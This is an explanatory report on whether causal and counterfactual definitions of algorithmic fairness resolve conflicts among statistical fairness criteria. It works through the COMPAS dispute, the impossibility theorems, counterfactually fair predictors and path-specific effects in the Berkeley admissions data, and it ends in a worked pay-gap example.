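# Causal and counterfactual fairness: do better models of the world dissolve conflicts of value?

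## Which fairness requirements conflict, and what would it mean for a better model to dissolve the conflict?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of when a rule that predicts something about people, such as whether a borrower will default or a defendant will commit another crime, treats groups fairly. Many definitions of fairness are statistical. They compare how often the rule gives each group a certain prediction, or how often it errs for each group. Causal definitions came later, and they concern how a protected attribute (a characteristic such as race or sex, on which decisions should not discriminate) influences the prediction. The best known, counterfactual fairness, requires that the prediction for a person would have been the same if that person's protected attribute had been different. Causal definitions appeal to people partly because the statistical ones conflict. When groups differ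 in how often the predicted outcome occurs, no realistic rule can satisfy all the statistical definitions, and some researchers hold that this conflict no longer matters once we have a good causal model.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The conflict became public in 2016 with a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing further crimes. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained two years of scores, checked which defendants the police arrested again within two years, and treated every score above 4 as a prediction of a new arrest. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that the errors differed by race. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of black defendants had scored above 4, compared with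 23% of white defendants. Among defendants with a new arrest, 48% of white defendants had scored 4 or lower, compared with 28% of black defendants.

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, answered that a higher-risk score meant much the same thing in both groups, since 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with such a score were arrested again. In a rejoinder titled *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores and colleagues also concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias.

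Northpointe and ProPublica largely agreed on the central figures. Northpointe said that one should expect uneven errors from unbiased scoring rules when groups have different distributions of scores. ProPublica granted that more black defendants would be classed as higher risk, because as a group they were more likely to be arrested again, but said this was "not the whole story". The statistician Andrew Gelman told the reporters that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and still be biased from the defendant's.

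### Three things one might want to equalize

A is the protected attribute, Y is the outcome (1 for a new arrest, 0 for none) and Ŷ is the prediction (1 for higher risk, 0 for low). A group's base rate, p, is the share of its members with Y = 1. In the Broward data it was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. These are arrest rates, so they depend on both what people did and whom the police caught.

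*Statistical parity*, also called demographic parity, requires the same rate of positive predictions in every group, so P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for every a. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to hiring or admissions, where the law may require proportional numbers, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

*Predictive parity* requires a given prediction to mean the same chance of the outcome in every group, so P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = a) does not depend on a. For scores with many values, such as 1 to 10, this is usually called calibration, and Flores and colleagues tested COMPAS for it. Chouldechova's version is weaker because it covers only the people whom the rule flags. It requires the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people for whom the outcome occurs, to be equal across groups. The case for predictive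 parity is that without it a judge has a reason to read the same score differently depending on the defendant's race.

*Equalized odds* requires the false-positive rate (FPR) and the true-positive rate (TPR) to be the same in every group. The FPR is the share of people without the outcome whom the rule flags, and the TPR is the share of people with the outcome whom it flags. The false-negative rate (FNR) is 1 − TPR, so it must be equal too. Defendants who would have stayed out of trouble have done nothing to deserve a higher score, and it seems wrong that their chance of getting one should depend on their race. The computer scientist Nathan Srebro objected that, under unequal error rates, one group bears the burden of the algorithm's uncertainty.

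ProPublica's counts, for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants, give these values for COMPAS:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Share with a higher-risk score | 59% | 35% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True-positive rate | 72% | 52% |

The tool came close to equal PPV and missed the other two requirements by a wide margin.

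### Why the requirements collide

The collision between equal PPV and equalized odds follows from counting. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The rule correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) of them and wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × FPR. PPV is the correct flags divided by all flags, so the ratio of wrong flags to correct flags must be (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal and solving for FPR gives the identity on which Chouldechova's argument rests:

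FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula is not specific to crime or algorithms. If two groups have the same positive predictive value and false-negative rate but different base rates, only the base-rate factor differs between them, so their false-positive rates must differ too.

Suppose PPV and the true-positive rate are both 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2. In the first group, 500 people have the outcome and the rule flags 300 of them. Since PPV is 0.6, those 300 are 60% of all flags, so the rule also flags 200 of the 500 people without the outcome. In the second group, it flags 120 of the 200 people with the outcome and 80 of the 800 without it. The false-positive rates match those from the identity, which gives 1 × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 0.4 for the first group and 0.25 × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 0.1 for the second. People without the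 outcome are four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the rule catches the same share of true cases.

This rule does not meet the stronger form of predictive parity, because among the people it does not flag, the outcome occurs for 40% of the first group and 10% of the second.

The same arithmetic shows how much of the COMPAS gap was avoidable. If white defendants had the same PPV and true-positive rate as black defendants but kept their own base rate of 39%, their false-positive rate would be about 27%, still far below black defendants' 45%. Closing the gap requires giving up equal PPV or equal true-positive rates. Chouldechova tried giving up equal PPV on the Broward data, according to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. She reinterpreted the scores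 so that they were wrong equally often about both groups. The share of higher-risk predictions that were correct stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants, so a higher-risk label now understated black defendants' risk relative to white defendants'.

Four groups of scholars, working separately, reached the impossibility within months of the original story. The most general statement is by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, who treat scores that estimate a probability where Chouldechova treats yes-or-no labels. They impose three conditions:

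- Calibration within groups: of the people in either group who receive a score of, say, 0.3, a fraction 0.3 have the outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions generalize equalized odds. The theorem is that all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction, meaning that everyone's probability of the outcome, given what the scorer knows about them, is 0 or 1.

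A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and z the average score of people without it. Balance requires x and z to be the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = p·x + (1 − p)·z, and hence z = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, z must equal both 1 − x and 0.25 × (1 − x), which is possible only if x = 1 and z = 0, meaning perfect prediction. When the base rates are equal, giving everybody the base rate as their score meets all three conditions, though it is no use for telling people apart.

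This result holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to a panel of experienced judges as much as to a program. Kleinberg and colleagues already assume that the scorer knows the true probability of the outcome for every combination of recorded features, so estimating those probabilities more accurately does not help. New information that pushes them towards 0 or 1 would help, and a more capable AI might be able to find it. Relaxing the three conditions slightly does not help much, because they can hold approximately only if the base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect.

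Statistical parity and predictive parity conflict for a different and simpler reason. A group's base rate is the average chance of the outcome across the predictions its members receive. If each prediction carries the same chance in both groups (predictive parity) and both groups receive each prediction equally often (statistical parity), their base rates must be equal. For example, suppose that in both groups a flag means a 60% chance of the outcome and no flag means 10%. The rule must then flag 80% of a group with a 50% base rate, but 20% of a group with a 20% base rate. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, state the standard result that the two criteria exclude each other except in the degenerate case where the outcome is independent of the protected attribute.

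Perfect prediction would not resolve this second conflict, because a perfect predictor flags exactly the people who will have the outcome, and they make up 50% of one group and 20% of the other.

### Causal models and the three steps of a counterfactual

Every criterion so far depends only on how often the combinations of A, Y and Ŷ occur. Causal definitions need more than frequencies, and the usual way to supply it is a structural causal model: a set of equations stating how each variable is produced by its causes and by unobserved background factors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the idea with a gas grill. The knob can stand at 0 (off), 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high), the flame and the meat take values on matching scales, and the remaining variables are 1 for yes and 0 for no:

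- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

A causal graph is a picture of the same structure, with an arrow into each variable from every variable in its equation. Here one chain of arrows runs from the knob through the gas level and the flame to the meat. The flame is a mediator on that chain, a variable through which an earlier cause has its effect. The graph contains less information than the equations because it shows which variables depend on which, but not how. Leaving out an arrow also means claiming that one variable has no direct effect on another. Anyone who draws this graph without an arrow from the knob straight to the meat is claiming that the knob can affect the meat only through the gas.

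An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, replacing the equation that normally determines it. For example, we can intervene on the flame by replacing its equation with Flame = 1, as if someone had poured kerosene into the grill and lit a low fire by hand. The other equations stay the same, so the meat changes, because it is downstream of the flame, but the knob does not. Intervening differs from observing because a person who sees a low flame on an ordinary evening can infer that the knob is probably on low, while a person who made the flame low by hand can infer nothing about the knob from it.

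A counterfactual adds knowledge of a particular case. It concerns what would have happened in this very instance had some variable been different. Suppose the cook always connects the gas and presses the igniter, but puts meat on the grill only every other evening. Tonight a guest receives a medium steak (Meat cooked = 2) and wonders how it would have turned out over a low flame. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, set out the standard procedure, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

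1. *Abduction.* Use the evidence to work out the background conditions. A medium steak is possible only if there was meat on the grill and the knob stood at 2.
2. *Action.* Replace the equation for the variable in question. The flame's equation gives way to Flame = 1.
3. *Prediction.* Solve the altered equations with the background conditions from the first step. Meat cooked = 1 × 1 = 1, so the steak would have been rare.

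The answer would be wrong without abduction. If we knew nothing else about the evening, setting the flame to low would yield a rare steak with probability one half, because there is no meat on half of all evenings. The guest's evidence settles whether there was meat. Often the evidence only narrows down the background conditions, and abduction then gives a probability distribution over them, which we use to calculate the answer.

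With people, the protected attribute takes the place of the flame. To work out what a lender's rule would have predicted for a particular woman had she been a man, we infer her background factors from her record, change the variable for sex from female to male, and recompute everything downstream of it, including the prediction and perhaps her occupation and income. The grill's design was known, but nobody has the equations that lead from sex to income, and Kusner and colleagues say that specifying them is a strong assumption.

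### The hypothesis, and how to judge it

Two counties could both produce exactly the COMPAS table above. In the first, black and white residents commit crimes at the same rate, but the police patrol black neighbourhoods more heavily. In the second, the police are even-handed, but local employers turn black applicants away, and people without work reoffend more. All the statistical criteria give the same results for both counties, since the frequencies are the same. Most people would regard the two situations as different and would propose different remedies.

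This gives some plausibility to the hypothesis this report tests, that conflicts between fairness requirements come from crude models of the world. On this view, predictive parity and equalized odds are summaries too coarse to capture what the people arguing over them care about. A model of how race comes to be associated with arrest would remove their reason for arguing.

Two proposals come close to claiming that a better model dissolves the conflict. Kusner and colleagues argue that if the protected attribute A is a cause of the outcome Y, then Y is a poor basis for decisions, and one should predict from factors that A does not cause. The outcome that remains is independent of A by construction, which they say makes the incompatibility of the error-rate and predictive-parity criteria "irrelevant". Plečko and Bareinboim keep Y as the target and sort the causal routes from A to the prediction.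 The business necessity set contains the routes through which a difference between groups is allowed to affect the prediction. They argue that an empty set leads to statistical parity and a set containing every route leads to predictive parity, so the two criteria are ends of a spectrum and "not really mutually exclusive". They also try this approach on the COMPAS data.

Predictive parity and equalized odds cannot both hold when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. This is a theorem, so no causal discovery about policing or employment can overturn it. Such a discovery might, however, remove someone's reason for insisting on one of the criteria, or for predicting the chosen outcome in the first place. The hypothesis that better models dissolve the conflict therefore has to be about the conflict between people who hold these requirements, and it needs a standard for when such a conflict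 is over.

A value conflict *dissolves* if the parties have nothing left to disagree about once they know the facts. Suppose an advocate of equalized odds suspects that arrest records reflect biased patrols, while an advocate of predictive parity thinks the records are a fair account of conduct. Both think that a defendant should answer only for conduct, so their disagreement is about whether the policing is biased. If evidence then establishes that they live in the first county, they can agree to predict offending rather than arrest. The base rates of offending are equal there, so the theorems no longer rule out satisfying both criteria, though measuring offending is a separate problem.

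A value conflict *relocates* if it returns as a dispute over what to put into a model or how to read its output. In the second county, the same two people could accept every equation in the true model and still disagree. One holds that a defendant should not spend longer in jail because employers discriminate. The other replies that a judge deciding on release needs to know the actual risk, whatever its source. They now argue over whether the route through unemployment may affect the score, rather than over error rates, and nothing in the model they share determines the answer.

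To tell whether a conflict has dissolved or only relocated, one has to find the step at which it disappears and check what justified that step. The conflict has dissolved if evidence could in principle settle the step, and relocated if somebody had to make a choice there that the original opponents would make differently. Both can happen in a single dispute, because better facts may settle only part of it. Relocation can still be useful, because an argument about one causal route is narrower than an argument about fairness in general, and the people in it may find it easier to see what they disagree about.

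## What does counterfactual fairness require, and how is such a predictor built?

Counterfactual fairness applies the three steps of abduction, action and prediction to a person. It needs a structural causal model that contains the protected attribute A, the person's other recorded features X, and the unobserved background factors U. Write Ŷ(A←a) for the prediction the person would receive if an intervention set A to a. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every record X = x and A = a, every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that A could take,

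P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides condition on the person's actual record. The left side keeps A at its actual value, while the right side changes A and everything it affects. Each possible prediction must have the same probability on both sides. The definition does not require accuracy, so a rule that gives everybody the same score satisfies it. It also assumes that we can meaningfully imagine a person with a different race or sex, which some people dispute.

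Suppose X is a test score and the model has the single equation X = A + U, so that belonging to group 1 adds one point. Take a person with A = 1 and X = 3. Abduction gives U = 2. With A set to 0, the same person would have scored 0 + 2 = 2. A predictor that returns X is not counterfactually fair, because its output drops from 3 to 2. Returning X − A instead makes the predictor counterfactually fair, since the output is 2 in both cases.

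A simpler test, switching A on the form but leaving the score at 3, gives the wrong answer for both predictors. X passes because it ignores A, while X − A fails because it moves from 2 to 3. The test is wrong because a person in group 0 who scores 3 has U = 3, not 2, so the switched form describes a different person.

### Why leaving out race can create unfairness

Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group are more likely than other people to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. The insurer wants to predict a customer's accidents (Y) and sees the customer's race (A) and car (X), but not their aggressiveness (U). The causal graph is A → X ← U → Y.

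An insurer that wants to be fair might delete race from its data and predict accidents from the color of the car. If aggressive drivers tend to choose red cars, red cars will have more accidents, and the insurer will charge more to cover them. Members of a racial group that drives red cars more often will then pay more on average, even if they are no more likely than anyone else to have an accident. In that case, leaving race out of the prediction creates an unfairness that didn't exist before.

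Let X measure a driver's taste for red on a continuous scale, with X = A + U and Y = U, where A is race and U is aggressiveness. Suppose half of all drivers have A = 1, so A has variance 0.25, and U is independent of A with variance 1. A regression of Y on X alone has slope Cov(X, Y)/Var(X) = 1/1.25 = 0.8, so two equally aggressive drivers of different races get predictions 0.8 apart. If the insurer includes both X and A in the regression, the best fit is X − A, which equals U. In this case the insurer has to use race to make a fair prediction, but uses it only to subtract the effect of race on X.

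An ordinary regression gets this right only because race has no effect on accidents. In a second example, a city predicts arrests (Y) from the neighbourhoods where people live (X). Housing is segregated, so race (A) affects the neighbourhood, and more police in a neighbourhood lead to more arrests. If Y = U + X, with X = A + U as before, a regression on X and A reproduces Y perfectly, but Y equals 2U + A, so the prediction changes with race. A fair prediction would have to be based on U alone.

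### Which variables a fair predictor may use

The general method rests on the lemma that any function of variables that A does not cause, directly or indirectly, is counterfactually fair. The proof starts with abduction, which uses the same record on both sides of the definition and so yields the same distribution for U. The action step then replaces only the equation for A. If W is a variable that A does not cause, no chain of arrows leads from A to W, so A does not appear in the equation for W or for anything upstream of it. Each value of U therefore produces the same W whatever A is, and a prediction that depends only on such variables must have the same distribution on both sides.

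A predictor can be counterfactually fair even if it uses a variable that A causes. For example, X − A is fair because the effect of A cancels out. Such cancellation usually can't be relied on, so Kusner and colleagues build their predictors from variables that A does not cause.

Few recorded variables meet that condition. People have their race and sex from birth, and both can affect schooling, neighbourhood, occupation, income and test scores, which make up much of what a lender or an admissions office knows about an applicant. Some variables that do qualify look suspicious. For example, the lemma would let a lender use the race of an applicant's mother, because the applicant's race does not cause it. Kusner and colleagues reply that the mother's race should then be listed as a protected attribute too. The background factors in U always qualify, since nothing in the model causes them, so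 in practice a counterfactually fair predictor often relies mainly on unobserved quantities.

The lemma also guarantees counterfactual fairness only if the causal graph is right. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, describe a case in which race affects education, education affects salary, and salary affects the kind of car a person buys. Someone who wants to predict salaries fairly might get the last arrow backwards and treat the car as a cause of salary. The car would then seem unaffected by race, so the predictor would use it even though it contains information about race.

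### The learning algorithm and its three levels of assumption

The algorithm, which Kusner and colleagues call FairLearning, takes a causal model as an input alongside the training data:

1. For each person in the training data, use the causal model to infer U from X and A. The record rarely pins U down exactly, so draw several plausible values.
2. Replace the person's row in the data with several rows, one for each draw.
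3. Train an ordinary predictor of Y, such as a logistic regression or a neural network, whose only inputs are U and any recorded features that A does not cause.
4. For a new person, infer U in the same way and average the predictions over its plausible values.

The protected attribute and the features it affects are used only to infer U. The outcome is used to train the predictor but not to infer a particular person's U, because a new applicant has no outcome yet.

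How much the modeller has to assume depends on where the inputs come from. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels, in order of increasing strength:

- Level 1 uses only recorded features that A does not cause. The modeller has to know which features those are, and need not know anything else about the causal structure.
- Level 2 adds latent variables, which are unobserved causes of the recorded features. The modeller proposes them from knowledge of the subject, and they influence the features with some randomness.
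- Level 3 makes the model fully deterministic. A common choice is to write each feature as a function of its causes plus an error term, so that one can calculate the error term exactly from the record and use it as an input.

Stronger assumptions let the predictor extract more information from the same record. Level 1 is easy to confuse with deleting A from the data, but an insurer that deletes race still uses the car, which Level 1 forbids. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, corrects a paper that confused the two. Silva, one of the four people who proposed counterfactual fairness, calls them diametrically opposite.

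### The law-school study

Kusner and colleagues tried the algorithm on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The survey records each student's race, sex, grade average before law school, entrance exam (LSAT) score and average grade in the first year of law school. The task was to predict the first-year grade. Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex affect the earlier grades, the LSAT score and the first-year grade, so a Level 1 predictor had no recorded feature to use.

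For Level 2 they proposed a latent variable, knowledge, that is normally distributed and independent of race and sex. In this model, a student's earlier grades, LSAT score and first-year grade each depend on knowledge, race and sex, with some random variation. They inferred each student's knowledge and predicted the first-year grade from that alone.

The Level 3 version has no knowledge variable. It models earlier grades as the sum of a constant, an effect of race, an effect of sex and an error term, and it models the LSAT in the same way. Kusner and colleagues estimated the error terms by predicting each score from race and sex and subtracting the prediction from the actual score. Suppose two applicants both have a grade average of 3.4, but the average is 3.0 among students of the first applicant's race and sex and 3.3 among students of the second's. Their error terms are 0.4 and 0.1, so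 the first applicant looks stronger on this measure. The model attributes the whole gap between 3.0 and 3.3 to the effects of race and sex, and none of it to factors merely correlated with them.

They trained every predictor on 80% of the students and tested it on the rest. The error in the table is the root-mean-square error, a measure of how far the predictions typically fall from the actual first-year grades.

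| Predictor | Inputs | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| All features | Earlier grades, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Race and sex left out | Earlier grades, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair, Level 2 | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair, Level 3 | Error terms of earlier grades and LSAT | 0.918 |

The fair predictors' errors are about 5% and 6% larger than the error of the predictor that uses all the variables. This may not be a real loss, because the errors are measured against actual first-year grades, which Kusner and colleagues think are biased.

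The test of fairness is harder to interpret. Nobody can observe what grades a student would have had if they were of another race, so Kusner and colleagues assumed that their Level 2 model was the true model of the world. They fitted it to the data, generated students from it with their actual and with altered race and sex, and compared the predictions. Changing race shifted the predictions of the model that uses all features and, to a lesser extent, those of the model without race and sex. Changing sex made little difference to either, because the fitted Level 2 model had only a very weak link from sex to earlier grades and the LSAT.

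So the researchers ran the test in a world built from their own assumptions. In that world, a predictor based on knowledge alone is fair because the model makes knowledge independent of race. Kusner and colleagues argue that this is no objection, because researchers usually assess causal methods in simulations where the assumptions hold, and checking the assumptions is a separate job. That seems a reasonable defence of the algorithm, but the study gives no evidence that the predictions were fair to the actual students. Their second study, of 38,609 stops of men by New York police in 2014, has the same limitation. Its latent variable is "criminality", which they again assume to be independent of race. They say that they do not claim a solid theoretical basis for that model.

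### Why not settle for an average effect?

A less demanding criterion would require only that A have no effect on predictions on average. If an intervention made everyone a woman, the share of positive predictions would have to be the same as if it made everyone a man. Kusner and colleagues reject this criterion because large effects on individuals can cancel out. Suppose a lender approves 50 of 100 female applicants, but would have approved the other 50 instead if they had all been men. The approval rate is 50% either way, so the average effect of sex is zero even though all 100 decisions depended on sex. The lender might deny that its decisions follow this pattern. Kusner and colleagues point out that this denial is itself "a counterfactual claim in disguise", and they prefer to state such claims openly.

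The individual criterion is harder to support with data than a criterion about average effects. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain that randomised trials can in principle supply average effects, because these depend only on how outcomes are distributed under each intervention separately. A claim about one individual links that person's outcomes under two interventions, and since nobody ever observes both, the link has to come from the equations.

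Even X = A + U contains an assumption of this kind. As Silva notes, it gives each person a single error term that stays the same whatever A is. Suppose instead that each person has a separate term for each group, and that for the test-taker with A = 1 and X = 3 these are 2 for group 1 and 0.5 for group 0. In group 0 this person would have scored 0.5, not 2. The predictor X − A would then change from 2 to 0.5, so it is no longer counterfactually fair. If both terms have the same distribution across the population, no experiment could distinguish this world from the original one.

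### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the definition from single predictions to prediction sets, which are ranges of values or lists of labels that contain the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. To decide whether a value belongs in a student's range, the method measures how badly the value fits the prediction for the actual student and for the same student with a different race, then combines the two measurements, for instance by averaging them. Both versions of the student therefore get the same range.

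They tested this on the law-school data. With the standard method, on average about 40% of the values covered by a student's two ranges fell in only one of them. The new method made the two ranges identical, and they still contained the right grade 90% of the time, but their average width grew from 2.85 to 3.11. The proof assumes that U is independent of A and that a person's record determines U exactly. As in 2017, the researchers generated the counterfactual students from a causal model they had fitted to the data.

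Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, make very similar assumptions. They use a latent variable, such as a student's ability, and redraw chance influences in the counterfactual world, so a noisy neighbour who disturbed the student's homework might not appear there. Under these conditions, counterfactual fairness amounts to statistical parity among people of equal ability. The method adjusts an existing predictor's output, but it requires knowledge of each person's ability and assumes that ability is independent of the protected attribute.

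*Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (2025) extends the definition from single decisions to sequences of decisions. In a programme for patients at risk of misusing opioids, for example, an algorithm decides each week whether a patient gets an automated call or a live counsellor. The 2025 method assumes that noise is added to the other influences on a patient's state. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) weakens this assumption, requiring only that each measurement has a single noise term and always rises with it. It still assumes that patients would keep their rank if their race were different, so that a patient at the 70th percentile of reported pain among comparable patients of the same race would also have been at the 70th percentile in the other group.

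Other methods try to avoid requiring a causal graph from the user. In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) generated data from about 1.5 million artificial causal models and trained a neural network to predict the outcomes that would have occurred without any influence from the protected attribute. Given a new dataset, the user only has to specify which column is the protected attribute. The method still relies on causal assumptions, which are built into the artificial data. In that data, the protected attribute always has two values and no causes. When they tested the network on data where the protected attribute did have causes, it behaved like an ordinary classifier and gave no protection. The method in *CAFE* (2026) also needs no graph, but it assumes additive and independent noise and no unobserved variables.

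*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm to find many causal graphs that fit the data, and reports how much the verdict on a predictor's fairness varies between graphs. The algorithm assumes that the data include every common cause of the measured variables. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) uses a language model to write each person's counterfactual record, changing whatever the model identifies as an effect of the protected attribute. This method assumes that the model can identify these effects correctly.

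A few methods use no causal model. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, run an existing predictor once with each value of the protected attribute, leave all other features unchanged, and average the two results. They acknowledge that this simplifies the original criterion. The procedure can also make a fair predictor unfair. In the test-score example, it turns the fair predictor X − A into X − 0.5, which gives the person with A = 1 a score of 2.5 but would have given the same person 1.5 in group 0.

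Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, also hold everything else fixed. They used an automated pipeline to build about 2,500 pairs of prompts from four public text collections. The prompts in each pair differ only in the race or gender they mention. The team found that standard reinforcement learning made answers better overall but widened the differences in quality between groups, and they developed training methods that narrow these differences. A good answer to a medical question, for example, may depend on the patient's sex, so they drew up a policy with domain experts for deciding when race or gender should matter. They labelled each pair under this policy and trained for equal treatment only where race or gender should not matter.

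## Which effects of race or sex on a decision count as unfair, and who decides?

Counterfactual fairness forbids every effect of the protected attribute on a prediction, whatever route the effect takes. Many people find this too strict, and their usual example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. For the autumn of 1973, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men who applied and 35% of the 4,321 women. Each department chose its own students, so in 1975 the statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues published an analysis in *Science* that compared men and women department by department. These are the figures for the six largest departments:

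| Department | Share of men admitted | Share of women admitted | Number of men applying | Number of women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |

Together these departments admitted 44.5% of the men and 30.3% of the women. Yet four of the six admitted a larger share of women than of men, and in the other two the difference was only 3 or 4 points. The overall gap arose because about half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most applicants, while only 7% of the women did. (The popular story that these figures led to a lawsuit seems to be false. *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends*, named after the statistical term for such reversals, describes a search for the court's opinion (2016) that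 turned up no case.)

If choice of department is a fair route from sex to admission, the admissions committees did little that was unfair. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, treat the route as fair and call the effect through it "not unfair". Bickel and his colleagues also thought the committees fair on the whole, but added that upbringing and education had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Loftus and colleagues point out that applicants had some say over where they applied but none over the gender norms they grew up with. They call the decision to treat the route as fair "a judgement call".

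Some disputes about Berkeley are factual. Perhaps certain departments had a reputation for treating women badly, which kept women from applying. Perhaps the women who applied to male-dominated departments were better qualified than the men, in which case equal admission rates would conceal discrimination. More data could settle either point, but not whether a university should make up for choices shaped by a sexist upbringing.

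### Direct, indirect and path-specific effects

We need a counterfactual in which the protected attribute has one value for one route and another value for the rest to measure how much of an effect travels along each route. Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome if the attribute were a but the mediator M took the value it would have had under a′. It is called a nested counterfactual because M(a′) is itself a counterfactual. At Berkeley, Y(woman, M(man)) is the outcome for an applicant whom the committees treat as a woman, but who applies where she would have applied had she been a man.

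Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, give the standard definitions, in which E stands for the average:

- Natural direct effect = E[Y(a, M(a′))] − E[Y(a′, M(a′))]
- Natural indirect effect = E[Y(a, M(a))] − E[Y(a, M(a′))]

The direct effect is the change in the outcome when the attribute changes but the mediator keeps its original value. The indirect effect is the further change when the mediator then takes the value it would have under the new attribute. They sum to the total effect because the intermediate outcome, with the new attribute and the original mediator value, cancels.

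We can estimate these effects for the six departments by applying one sex's admission rates to the other sex's pattern of applications. This assumes that no unrecorded factor, such as academic preparation, affects both department choice and admission.

| | Applications distributed as men's were | Applications distributed as women's were |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted at men's rates | 44.5% | 30.3% |
| Admitted at women's rates | 51.5% | 30.3% |

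If we start from men and change to women, the direct effect is 51.5 − 44.5, or 7 points in women's favour, and the indirect effect is 30.3 − 51.5, or 21.2 points against them. If we start from women instead, the direct effect is zero and the indirect effect accounts for the whole gap of 14.2 points. The results differ because department A strongly favoured women but received few applications from them, so its preference affects the average much more under the men's pattern of applications. By either calculation, the committees did not disadvantage women on average.

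With more than one mediator, there are more routes to tell apart. Nabi and Shpitser imagine an agency that hires construction workers. An applicant's sex could affect the decision directly, through the number of children the applicant has, or through a test of physical strength. They consider the strength test a fair route for this job and the other two routes unfair. If the number of children does not affect strength, the unfair effect is

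E[Y(woman, children(woman), strength(man))] − E[Y(man)]

where Y(man) has every variable at the value it would take for a man. This is a path-specific effect, the part of a causal effect that travels along chosen routes. For an accounting job, Nabi and Shpitser would treat the strength test as unfair too. The causal graph could be the same for both jobs, so the graph cannot tell us which routes to choose.

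Path-specific fairness requires that a protected attribute not affect the decision through the routes chosen as unfair. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) defines this as the average decision staying the same when we change people's protected attribute along the unfair routes only and keep its actual value along all others. If every route counts as unfair and we compare people with identical records, this amounts to counterfactual fairness. *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that a single formula covers most earlier causal definitions, with the user specifying which routes to examine and which facts about a person to hold as given. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) reviews nineteen such definitions.

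### A pay gap with no disputed facts

At Berkeley, disagreement about the facts is mixed up with disagreement about values. To separate them, consider an invented firm whose salaries follow two equations that everybody accepts:

- Salary = 2A + 3M
- M = 4A + noise

Salary is in thousands of dollars above a common starting point. A is 1 for men and 0 for women, and M is the number of years a person worked without a break before joining the firm. The noise covers everything else that affects M and has the same average for both sexes.

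The firm pays a man 2 more than a woman with the same experience, so the direct effect is 2. Men also have four more years of experience on average, and each year is worth 3, so the effect through experience (M) is 12 and the total gap is 14. The unfair gap is 2 if paying for experience is fair, and 14 if the effect through experience is also unfair.

A woman with five years of experience earns $15,000 a year. If M is a fair route for sex to affect pay, she should earn $17,000. If it is unfair, she should earn $29,000, because as a man she would have had nine years of experience. Two people who accept both equations can disagree by $12,000 a year about what the firm owes her.

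A more detailed model would not remove the choice. Suppose researchers find that one of the four years is due to earlier employers who refused to hire women, and the other three to women spending more time raising children. The effect through M then splits into parts worth 3 and 9, so the unfair gap could be 2, 5, 11 or 14, depending on which parts we count.

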